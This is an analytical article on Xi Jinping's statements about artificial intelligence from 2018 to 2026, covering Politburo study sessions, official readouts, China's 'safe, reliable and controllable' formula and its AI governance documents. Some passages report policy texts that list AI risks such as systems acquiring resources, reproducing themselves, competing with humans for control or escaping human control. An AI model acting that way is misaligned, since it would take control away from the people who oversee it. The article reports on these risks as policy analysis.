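# Xi Jinping's statements on artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2026

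## The October 2018 study session: AI as a development priority

Xi Jinping has been general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party since 2012 and president of China since 2013. He has mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) in many speeches and letters, usually as one item in a list of new technologies. Most discussion of his views focuses on two longer speeches to the Politburo, the party's policymaking body of about 25 members. In October 2018 he treated AI mainly as a means of growth and national strength. In April 2025 he also spoke of "unprecedented" risks. Foreign analysts disagree over whether he changed his mind or only put more emphasis on points he had made since 2018. The answer depends partly on the 2018 speech, and its public record is incomplete.

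### How a study session works

Xi gave both speeches at Politburo collective study sessions, where an expert lectures the party's top leaders on one subject and the general secretary then speaks. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, began the practice in December 2002. CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists a session as recently as April 2026, at which Xi spoke about disaster preparedness.

*The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Lu 2007) describes in detail how the sessions worked under Hu Jintao. A session was supposed to last two hours. Two lecturers spoke for 40 minutes each, half an hour of discussion followed, and Hu summed up in ten minutes. The Central Committee's Policy Research Office chose the topic and handed it to a ministry, which put together a team of researchers and picked the lecturers. The team usually had three months to prepare. Party officials then checked the text and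 sat through two or three full rehearsals, where they commented even on the lecturers' volume and pace.

So the lecture is unlikely to surprise the leader who hears it. A 2025 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk describes much the same process under Xi, and concludes that sessions mostly "solidify and broadcast the leader's views" on a policy that is already taking shape. The intended audience is the party's own officials. According to Lu, staff of the party's General Office told Chinese reporters that the sessions matter more for carrying out policy than for making it. Ministries sometimes repeat the wording, as when the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted a 2019 study session.

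Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes an official summary, or readout, that mostly paraphrases Xi with phrases such as "Xi stressed" and "Xi pointed out". It does not release a transcript, and it reduces the discussion to a stock sentence about the comrades of the Politburo listening carefully. The discussions may involve more than listening. One former lecturer told China Daily (2007) that the leaders sometimes disagreed and that debates could be "quite vigorous". If anyone argued about the dangers of AI in October 2018, the readout would not show it.

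### Which sources come closest to Xi's view

The full text of a speech under Xi's name is the most direct evidence, although party editors may have worked on it. These texts often appear late. Xi addressed a national science conference on 24 June 2024, and the party journal *Qiushi* printed the speech nine months later as *朝着建成科技强国的宏伟目标奋勇前进* ("Forging ahead toward the grand goal of a science and technology power"; Xi, 2025). Dated extracts in party compilations come next, because they give his words but an editor chooses the passages. A readout appears sooner and carries official authority, but someone other than Xi decides what to keep and how to phrase it.

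Collective documents, such as the decisions of party plenums and the plans of the State Council (China's cabinet), are less direct sources. They may influence what officials do more than a speech does, but many people draft them, so a phrase in one is poor evidence of what Xi personally thinks. State-media commentary ranks last because it is weak evidence of what Xi said, though it is good evidence of how the party wants people to understand him.

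The 2018 speech on AI falls between these grades. In May 2023 Xinhua issued a guide, carried by Zhengzhou Daily (2023), to a new book of Xi's writings on technological self-reliance. The book contains fifty texts from 2013 to 2022. The AI speech is among them, but only as "main points" (要点), according to the copy of the guide in Sichuan University's *学习贯彻习近平新时代中国特色社会主义思想主题教育党支部学习参考资料*, a study pack for party branches. A 2021 speech on the digital economy appears more fully, as the "main part" (主要部分) of what Xi said. The guide's summary of the AI speech covers competition, industry and daily life, but not risk.

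A different party compilation, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences published in April 2023, has longer extracts, including two paragraphs on the dangers of AI that Xinhua left out of the readout. These paragraphs are important for interpreting the speech.

### "Safe" or "secure", and two kinds of control

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and readers have to infer which is meant from context. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, points out that this blurs together worries as different as catastrophe from extremely capable systems, the cybersecurity of AI models, and the policing of politically sensitive content. Anquan is also the first word of the standing official formula that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). DigiChina, a project on Chinese technology policy, translated anquan in this formula as "safe"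 in 2017 and "secure" in 2018.

In the formula, "controllable" (可控) describes AI. Chinese leaders also use a longer phrase, "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), for technology that China can make and run without depending on foreign suppliers. Xi applied it to "key core technologies" on a visit to the appliance maker Gree on 22 October 2018, nine days before the AI session. In the 2025 readout, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, it applies to chips and software. The two properties are independent, since a fully "autonomously controllable" chip could still run a model that nobody can control.

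### The readout of 31 October 2018

The session came fifteen months after the State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. Under the plan, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep step with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The lecturer, Gao Wen of Peking University, sat on the government committee formed to help implement the plan. (In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities.) ChinaTalk sees the session as a way of telling officials how to interpret the plan, and the text supports that reading.

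According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi began by describing AI as a driving force of a new technological and industrial revolution. He called developing it faster a "strategic issue" that bears on whether China can seize the opportunity. He then compared AI to a "lead goose" (头雁), the bird at the head of the formation, because it pulls other technologies along. He listed its new characteristics, including deep learning, cooperation between humans and machines, and "autonomous operation". He presented the last of these as a fact about the technology, without expressing concern. Faster development, he said, would help China "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition".

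Xi told scientists to charge into the "no man's land" at the frontier of AI research, and he wanted China in the front ranks of AI theory. He said the country had to address its weak points and make sure that core AI technologies were "firmly grasped in our own hands". He listed China's vast data and huge domestic market as advantages, and wanted demand to guide research. He also called for more training of specialists.

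Xi then turned to the economy. China was moving, in the party's terms, from high-speed growth to high-quality growth, which relies less on volume and more on productivity. Xi said this shift urgently needed innovations like AI. He wanted AI used in agriculture, manufacturing and services, and he listed many sectors where it should create new growth, from supply chains to green industry.

The last long paragraph covers people's livelihoods and government. Xi asked for AI in education, medicine, housing, transport, and care for elderly and disabled people. He wanted systems that would help officials make decisions and predict what the public needs. He also called for smart cities and for the "deep application" of AI in public security, which includes policing and surveillance.

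The readout addresses risk in only two sentences, directly after a call to use AI to improve public services and social governance. The first calls for China to analyse and prevent the potential risks of AI, safeguard the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". The second calls for it to study the legal, ethical and social questions and build up the laws, institutions and moral principles that would keep AI's development "healthy". The readout closes by telling officials to learn about AI and give it more policy support, and overall it contains far more instructions on developing AI than on restraining it.

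### What "controllable" meant in 2018

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that when senior leaders used the formula in these years, the context pointed more to national security and sovereign control over AI than to the technical safety of the systems. On this reading, they were largely not referring to frontier AI safety, which is the prevention of large-scale harm from the most capable systems.

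Parts of the readout support him. "National security" appears in the same sentence as the formula, and public security is mentioned nearby. The text never mentions the possibility of an AI system that its operators cannot stop or correct. Other remarks by Xi from those months also point to political control. In January 2019, at a study session on the media, he wanted mainstream values to steer "algorithms", according to the extracts from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

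The sovereignty half of the argument looks weaker. Xi discussed dependence on foreigners several paragraphs before he used "controllable", in the passage on core technologies, and he used different words for it. "Controllable" comes after a reference to risks "in the development of AI" and just before he turns to law and ethics, so it would be odd for it to mean supply chains there.

Extracts from the Chinese Academy of Sciences include paragraphs missing from the readout. In them, Xi called AI a "double-edged sword" that might disrupt employment, law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge international norms. He cited the physicist Stephen Hawking for the view that powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing for humanity. He followed this immediately with the formula that China must prepare in advance and ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. He admitted that Chinese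 research on AI safety was "relatively weak" and that policy and law lagged behind. He asked for a system to supervise and assess AI safety, and for a mechanism to monitor dangers and give early warning. He also asked for research into how AI would affect national security and the protection of secrets, which again reflects Sheehan's point.

The compilation appeared more than four years after the speech, when interest in AI risk had grown, which may have influenced the editors' choice of extracts. It seems unlikely that they invented the passage, though. It ends with the same sentence on law and ethics that Xinhua printed in 2018, so Xinhua's readout looks like a condensed version of it. According to the compilation, Xi also said similar things elsewhere. In September 2018 he wrote to the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI raised new questions of law, security, employment, ethics and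 governance, which countries should work through together. In January 2019 he told senior officials to speed up early-warning systems for technological risks and legislation on AI, gene editing and self-driving cars.

It is harder to say how much of this was conviction, because Xi's speechwriters were using language already in common use. The list of harms, from employment to international norms, follows the 2017 plan almost word for word and in the same order. Hawking's line was also familiar in China. Hawking (2017), in *霍金最新演讲:让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园*, had told a Beijing conference by video that powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity". In the autumn of 2018, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu used the same double-edged sword metaphor in a lecture to China's legislature. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition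 and Policy*, contrasted an "angel camp" with a "devil camp" that thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and then told the legislators that general AI was still in its starting phase.

Sheehan therefore seems right about the emphasis, and right that the technical safety of AI systems was at most a marginal theme. But "national security and sovereign control" is too narrow a description of the speech. Xi had a wide range of social and security harms in mind, and he alluded once to the idea that powerful AI might turn out very badly for humanity. At the time, officials across the country received only the readout, which left out the mention of Hawking and the admission that safety research was weak.

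### How the session looked from abroad

Foreign observers at the time saw the session as part of a technology race. That day, Bishop (2018), in *Politburo signals more support for economy*, told readers of his China newsletter that Xi had made clear the goal of seizing the commanding heights of AI and becoming self-reliant in its core technologies. Gitter, Bowie and Callan (2018), in *Weekly Report 2|4 10.27.2018-11.2.2018*, highlighted the description of AI as an "important strategic tool" for winning global competition.

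The trade war with the United States influenced these readings. The Politburo had met on the worsening economy before the AI study session, and South China Morning Post's *Develop and control* put Xi's remarks in the context of American complaints about Chinese industrial policy. The article explained the "control" in its headline as a firm grasp of core technologies, and noted that the session was the first time Xi had gathered the Politburo to study AI. *China-Internal*, a brief from the Indian think tank CCAS, connected the speech to American limits on which technologies and companies China could buy.

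These readings match the emphasis of the readout. They also partly reflect what was available in English, since DigiChina noted that official media gave much less detail in English than in Chinese. China Daily's *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (2018) covered growth, core technologies, industrial uses and the training of specialists, but left out the two sentences on risk.

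## Human control and safety oversight enter official language, 2021 to 2024

The 2018 formula did not specify who should control AI, or how. An expert committee of the science ministry gave an early answer in the ethical norms it published on 25 September 2021. One norm, as translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), is to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

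The committee said control meant that people must be able to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction or shut the system down at any time. These are mostly product users' rights, and they appear among rules on privacy, bias and accountability. The committee did not discuss systems that might resist a shutdown. It told readers neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks, and it set no penalties.

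Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank Merics, quoted in South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*, called the norms the first government specification on AI ethics, after a period of "high-level principles". Sheehan reads them as the first hint that worries about frontier AI safety were reaching policymakers, but notes that they were soft law from a single ministry. The wording of the norms only weakly supports his reading. The later work of the committee's chair, Xue Lan, adds a little more support, because in October 2023 he co-wrote a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction.

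### The first statements after ChatGPT

On 28 April 2023, months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Xi chaired a Politburo meeting on the economy. The readout, Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), has one sentence on "artificial general intelligence". It calls for attention to the technology's development, a good environment for innovation, and "high alert against risks". It directly follows one on electric vehicles and charging piles, in a paragraph about modernising industry.

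The English conveys more alarm than the Chinese. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translated the last few words (重视防范风险) as a call to attach importance to "risk prevention". Heide noted that the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either artificial general intelligence or "general-purpose" AI. The Politburo may therefore have had products like ChatGPT in mind rather than machines with human-level abilities.

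Reporters focused on the risk. Jiang and Feng wrote in the South China Morning Post that China's leaders had "gone public with their concerns". In ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, Irene and Westgarth thought this was the first time the phrase had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi, and wondered what "risk prevention" meant. But the readout attributes the sentence to the meeting collectively, not to Xi. A week later, Xi himself talked about opportunity. Pan reported in *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence* that he wanted China to use AI to build a modern industrial system.

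Beijing's city government seems to have taken the Politburo's sentence mainly as an order to develop AI. Within weeks it had drawn up plans to pool and subsidise computing power and collect more training data. According to Heide, the plans also included independent tests of large models, security reviews for models that could sway public opinion, and research on "intent alignment", which means getting a system to do what people intend.

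On 30 May Xi chaired the party's National Security Commission. The readout, Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), calls for better "security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". Heide credits Xi with what seems to be the same phrase, worded as "AI safety governance", but here too Xinhua attributes it to the meeting. "Security" is probably the better translation of *anquan*, because the same sentence includes a call for officials to safeguard "political security", a term for the party's hold on power.

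The readout also mentions "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios" and includes a call for an early-warning system, both of which concern national security in general. AI was a small part of what the commission discussed, but the Associated Press's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) opened with it and described a real tension between the party's wish to lead in the technology and its worry about the consequences.

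### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. He spent two sentences on it, in the fifth of eight items in his speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023). In them he said China was ready to work with other countries on "sound, orderly and secure AI development", but did not mention human control.

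That wording appears in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) itself, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It calls on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It also proposes a testing and assessment system based on risk levels, with stricter or looser management for different categories of AI. Other safety clauses call for international work against misuse by terrorists and criminal groups, prudence in military AI, and technical tools to prevent AI risks. The preamble refers to "unpredictable risks" and repeats the 2018 formula with "equitable" added at the end.

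In the diplomatic clauses, the ministry said that all states, large or small and however governed, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. This was a complaint about American policy, and Washington had just tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China. The ministry also wanted developing countries to have more say and supported talks at the United Nations on a new international institution to govern AI.

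A few clauses address widely recognised harms and also serve the party's interests. For example, China opposes using AI to spread disinformation or to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". Most governments recognise disinformation as a harm, but the reference to social order also protects the party from criticism generated by foreign AI systems.

Sheehan argues that the initiative turned the 2021 wording on human control into a principle endorsed by the top leadership. That seems right, since Xi launched the document himself, but the principle may not have been what mattered most to Beijing. The same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the initiative's core components in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). They include risk-based testing, equal treatment, opposition to blocs, help for developing countries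 and a UN institution, but not human control. International Business Times also led its report with "equal rights". Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang (2023), asked in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* for the text to go to the whole General Assembly.

### Statements agreed with other governments

Two weeks after Xi's speech, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology attended the AI Safety Summit in Britain, and China joined 28 other parties in signing its declaration. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) goes well beyond anything in the initiative, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

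China signed the declaration, but Xi did not write it. Sheehan is cautious about how much the signature proves. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials had often said they feared exclusion from international rule-making on AI. Signing kept China included whether or not its officials shared the concerns in the declaration.

Xi was more directly involved a year later, when he met President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, and called it a step forward on "AI safety and risk".

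The two accounts differ on the rest of the AI discussion. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed prudence in military AI. None of that appears in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), where the leaders affirm international cooperation and "AI for good for all". The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang for Xinhua omits the same points, but it puts the nuclear point at the end of its sentence on AI, so the connection between the two was not just an American interpretation.

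According to the Chinese account, Xi named AI, alongside climate change, as a global challenge that needed cooperation between the two countries. The nuclear statement is the most concrete limit on the use of AI that he endorsed in these years, but it covers only one military decision, not the behaviour of AI models in general.

### The Third Plenum clause

In July 2024 the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. China Daily (2024) reported that the committee adopted its resolution on 18 July and published it on 21 July. The resolution is a collective document, but Xi (2024) presented it to the meeting on the Politburo's behalf in *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee*.

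AI was a minor topic in the Third Plenum's plan of 300 reform measures. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, counted four mentions. AI appears in a list of strategic industries, next to aviation and biomedicine, and in a list of fields for international cooperation. Generative AI appears in the section on the internet and public opinion. The mention that drew attention abroad is the fourth, which calls for establishing an AI safety oversight system (建立人工智能安全监管制度).

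In the official English text, the party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." His wording is stronger because "oversight" could mean little more than keeping watch, while jianguan (监管) is the ordinary Chinese word for what a regulator does. The official translators chose "safety" for anquan, though in the previous sentence they had used both "biosafety and biosecurity" for a single Chinese term.

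The clause is in the resolution's chapter on national security, under public security governance. That item begins with major emergencies and disaster relief, then covers workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biological threats. Its last sentence covers cybersecurity and AI together. Sheehan infers from this order that the party had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He rules out censorship as the subject because the resolution deals with AI-generated content elsewhere.

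His point about censorship is well supported. The comparison with disasters is plausible but less certain, because the sentence that mentions AI also mentions cybersecurity and could just as well be about protecting AI systems from hackers.

Xi had already asked for an AI supervision system in 2018, in a passage that Xinhua left out of the readout. Some observers thought the request was newer, including China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese official language, which traced the idea to the October 2023 initiative. By 2024 the request was part of a public resolution that party committees at every level had to carry out.

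### What officials said the clause meant

The party's later explanations of the resolution differed in emphasis. According to Sheehan, an official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the dangers that Western researchers associate with frontier AI. The risks it mentioned are much the same as those the State Council listed in 2017 and Xi repeated in 2018. A later op-ed in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, came closer to the Western debate by calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable.

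On 12 August, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of China's internet regulator, gave Xinhua his account of the plenum. According to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety in China, he discussed building up China's own large models and computing power, then guiding the use of AI in various sectors, and then standards to maintain "safety/security bottom lines".

In September a standards committee under the same regulator published an AI Safety Governance Framework. China Media Project reported that it includes the possibility of AI acquiring resources, reproducing itself and competing with humans for control. This explicit description of loss of control comes at the end of a long list of risks, which also includes leaks of state secrets, threats to "ideological security" and foreign attempts to block China's AI supply chain. The framework is not binding, and Xi did not write it.

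### Development as a form of security

Throughout these years officials presented development and security as goals that support each other. The 2023 initiative calls for "equal emphasis" on the two, and the plenum resolution calls for them to "reinforce each other". Officials reasoned that China needs security to keep growing, and needs growth and technology to remain secure.

Sheehan reports that scholars and policy advisers discussing AI often cite an old party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." According to The Economist's August 2024 article *Is Xi an AI doomer?*, the science minister, Yin Hejun, used a version of the slogan earlier that year to argue for faster progress. Neither source attributes the saying to Xi.

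The broad meaning of the word anquan makes the argument easier to make. A country that falls behind its rivals lacks anquan, and so does a country with an AI system it cannot control, so an official can treat both as the same kind of risk and decide that falling behind is the greater one. The saying does not rule out safety work, but it makes it hard to argue for slowing down, because a slowdown itself counts as a security risk. Sheehan concluded that catching up with the United States would remain a top priority and that safety work would probably grow alongside it.

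### How foreign analysts read the change

Sheehan made the fullest case at the time that concern about AI safety in China was real and growing. He argued that it began among scientists around 2020 and spread to policymakers after ChatGPT's release. Scientists influencing policymakers in this way is more plausible in China than in the United States, because Chinese academics sit on government advisory bodies and company executives have less influence over public debate.

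Andrew Yao was the most important of these scientists. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and returned from the United States in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He spoke about AI safety occasionally from about 2020, and more urgently in 2023, when he wrote the paper on extreme risks with Xue and the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. At the July 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he called for research to shift towards safety. But the leadership was hearing different views from its scientists. Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo in 2018, told the same conference that artificial general intelligence was a distant possibility.

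Sheehan did not claim to know how far the worry had spread at the top. He thought Bletchley might reflect diplomacy more than conviction, and he called the evidence from the plenum mixed. In his first reaction, a thread quoted by Bit Wise, he had more boldly called the clause "the clearest indication we've seen" that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leadership. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, also called the official guidance on the clause one of the strongest public signals so far. Ng noted that the guidance referred favourably to the international safety summits and to European AI legislation.

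The Economist described an elite split between Yao and other scientists, who thought AI might threaten the human race, and people like Zhu Songchun, a party adviser who compared AI to the Mao-era programme to build nuclear weapons. Within the government, the industry ministry had raised safety concerns, while the science ministry, the economic planners and most security officials worried more about falling behind America. A national AI law had dropped off the year's agenda because of these disagreements.

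This account fits the documents, which combine safety clauses with demands for faster development. The article's evidence about Xi himself is weaker. It calls the plenum his "clearest signal yet" that he took the warnings seriously, and cites a letter and a study guide as support.

Xi sent the letter to Yao in June 2024. The article describes it as praising Yao's work on AI but does not quote it. Even if that description is accurate, the praise does not show that Xi agreed with Yao's warnings. Yao also created an elite computer science class whose graduates have founded leading AI companies, so even a leader who cared only about growth would have had good reason to thank him.

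The study guide contains stronger language. According to *The Economist*, it told officials to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety", and described AI as a technology that would determine "the fate of all mankind". The article says Xi "is said to have personally edited" the guide, but does not name a source. The guide may be the party book on the plenum that CSIS calls *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Teams at two publishing houses compiled that book, one under the party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, and CSIS does not mention Xi among the compilers. The quotations are therefore good evidence of what the party wanted its officials to learn about AI, but not of what Xi thought.

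## The April 2025 study session and the dispute over what it meant

Better evidence of Xi's own views came on 25 April 2025, when he chaired the Politburo's second study session on AI. A few months earlier DeepSeek, a little-known startup in Hangzhou, had released models that performed about as well as the best American ones. ChinaTalk calls DeepSeek the obvious reason for the session, since preparations that began in January would have finished in about April. *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), by the research firm Trivium China, also credits DeepSeek with moving AI to the top of the technology agenda. It predicts a wave of state support, some of which it expects local officials to waste on weak companies.

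Chinese leaders also had reasons to worry. The United States and its allies had spent more than two years restricting China's access to advanced chips. Washington was also preparing the AI Diffusion Framework, a wider scheme to control where in the world companies could build advanced AI.

### The readout

Xinhua put self-reliance and applications in its headline, and the readout covers them in that order. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), Xi said China's AI had advanced across the board but still had "deficiencies and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies. CSET's translation omits this sentence, so in that version Xi tells officials to face up to gaps he has not mentioned.

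Xi wanted researchers to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and to build a hardware and software base that did not depend on foreign suppliers. He also wanted AI to change how scientists in every field do research.

Xi listed China's advantages in applying AI as plentiful data, a complete range of industries and a huge market. He wanted companies to lead in turning research into products, working with universities, institutes and users. The state would build computing infrastructure, open up data, and help through taxes, government procurement, intellectual property rules and finance. Schools would teach AI at every stage.

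Xi then said, in CSET's translation, that AI brings "an unprecedented opportunity for development" and "unprecedented risks and challenges". He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines. He also asked for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response systems to ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. The readout contains no detail on what these systems would watch for or who would run them.

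CSET's translation calls both the opportunities and the risks "unprecedented", but Xi used two different words. He called the opportunities 前所未有, which means "unprecedented", and the risks 前所未遇, which is closer to "not encountered before". Xinhua's English version keeps the difference, with "risks and challenges not seen before". The Chinese suggests unfamiliar risks more than enormous ones, although the difference is slight and may be only stylistic.

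In the last paragraph, on international cooperation, Xi said AI could be a public good that benefits humanity. He offered to help countries of the Global South build their technical abilities, and he wanted governments to agree soon on a global framework and standards for governing AI.

Four days later Xi visited an incubator in Shanghai that houses more than 100 companies working on large models. According to Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025), he said AI was entering "a phase of explosive growth". He tried on smart glasses and joined young developers in a discussion about the "autonomous evolution" of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. He urged Shanghai to lead in developing and governing AI. Xinhua's report mentioned the study session but left out the warning about risks.

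### Comparison with 2018

The table below sets CSET's translation beside DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018).

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated subject | The current state and trends of AI development | Strengthening the development and regulation of AI |
| Place of the risk passage | Inside the last paragraph, on livelihoods and government | A paragraph of its own, second from last |
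| Length of the risk passage | Two sentences, 75 words in English | Two sentences, 74 words in English |
| Measures named | Analysis and prevention of risks; research on legal, ethical and social questions; laws, institutions and moral principles | Laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines; technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response |
| International content | Global competition, but nothing on cooperation | Cooperation, help for the Global South, common rules and standards |
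| What stayed the same | AI as a "strategic technology"; core technology in Chinese hands; data and market size as strengths; "safe, reliable and controllable" | The same points |

The risk passage in the 2025 readout is not longer than the one from 2018, but it takes up a larger share because the readout is shorter overall. The change in the session's subject may matter more. The Politburo studied how AI was developing in 2018, while the 2025 subject included regulation (监管), the same word the party had used in the Third Plenum clause.

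In the longer extracts from the 2018 speech, Xi had already asked for a mechanism to monitor dangers and give early warning, so emergency response seems to be the main addition in 2025. The appeal for cooperation had not appeared in earlier readouts, but Xi had made it in his September 2018 letter to the World AI Conference.

Neither readout specifies which risks Xi meant. The 2018 readout at least mentions "national security" in the same sentence, a clue that the 2025 paragraph lacks. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, described two essays that party journals had published in the weeks before the session. In one, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI was increasing technological risks and intensifying competition between countries. In the other, the international relations scholar Lu Chuanying argued that existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's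 survival, belonged on the national security agenda. Writers could evidently discuss extreme risks in the party press by early 2025, but that does not show that Xi had them in mind. Xi was a little more specific in January 2026, when he asked for the same three systems in a speech on future industries and gave "technology out of control" (技术失控) as one example of the risks.

### How specialists read the session

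The week after the session, several specialists responded in a DigiChina forum, *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued most strongly that the session marked a change. He called Xi's words on "unprecedented risks" his "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date", and he took the list of measures as a sign that regulation would follow soon. But he described concern about AI safety as a minority position in Chinese policy circles.

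Singer's claim holds for the readouts. It looks weaker against the 2018 extracts, because the line from Hawking that Xi cited in them is more direct than anything in the 2025 readout.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI agreed that "unprecedented" suggested greater concern, because Chinese leaders had not used the word for AI's risks before. They also thought it unusual for such a document to have a whole paragraph on safety. But they concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy, because the formula was old and the Third Plenum had already called for oversight. They doubted that the call for faster rule-making would change much, since the agencies that write technical standards already had detailed plans. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems.

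Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed when the technology had changed so much. She found no mention of language models, generative AI, agents, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. She thought officials were aware of these things, since they had been regulating generative AI, but they apparently did not want to put them at the centre.

The Shanghai visit supports that distinction. Xi spent part of it listening to developers talk about agents, so he knew about the newer technology and was interested in it. The general style of party documents does not fully explain why the April 2025 readout left it out, because the Politburo's April 2023 readout mentioned "artificial general intelligence". Toner is probably right that the omission was a choice, though the reason is unclear.

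Two other contributors to DigiChina's forum focused on the passages about development. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the demand for home-grown chips and software as a direct response to American policy. He thought Chinese leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and he summed up their attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued instead that China expects to compete with the United States by using AI throughout its economy and does not see the contest as a race to AGI. She thought DeepSeek's success had not changed the strategy, in which the state provides support and organisation but relies on the market for breakthroughs.

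In the readout, Xi's wish to "win superiority" through basic research and chips fits Triolo's account, and the emphasis on companies and applications fits Loke's. Neither account conflicts with Singer's, because he wrote mainly about a paragraph that Triolo and Loke hardly discuss.

Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute expected Beijing to promote advanced AI and govern it at the same time. She disagreed with people who assume the party would never allow AGI because it could not control the technology. She thought officials seemed "tacitly supportive", provided the technology was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Part of her evidence was Xi's call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift", a phrase American AI executives also use. But in the readout the phrase refers to how scientists do research, so it is weak evidence of Xi's attitude to AGI. Her broader expectation fits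 the rest of the speech, where Xi asked for both faster development and more regulation.

### What the lecturers suggest about Xi

Because the readout is so general, some analysts looked for clues in the party's choice of lecturers. The anonymous ChinaTalk article points out that both experts who have briefed the Politburo on AI, Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, have spoken about its risks. It compares them to Hinton and Bengio, who warn of catastrophe, rather than to Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer sceptical of such warnings.

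For Gao, the evidence is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on which he was the last of seven authors. It warned that humanity "might face significant security risks" in an age of AGI. It traced the risks to models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machines with an "autonomous consciousness" that people cannot control. It proposed assessing such systems by their abilities, motivations and behaviour, and giving them human values.

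The paper treats loss of control as a serious problem, but it appeared more than two years after Gao's lecture, so it cannot be why the party chose him in 2018. His later writing is mostly about growth. In February 2025 he explained Xi's thinking on AI in a *People's Daily* article, *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, where he called the technology "a strategic high ground in great power competition". The full Chinese text, reposted by the website Laoyaoba, has one paragraph on ethics and safety near the end. In it Gao listed data security, algorithmic discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, and asked for research on controlling the risks of large models, but he did not mention catastrophe.

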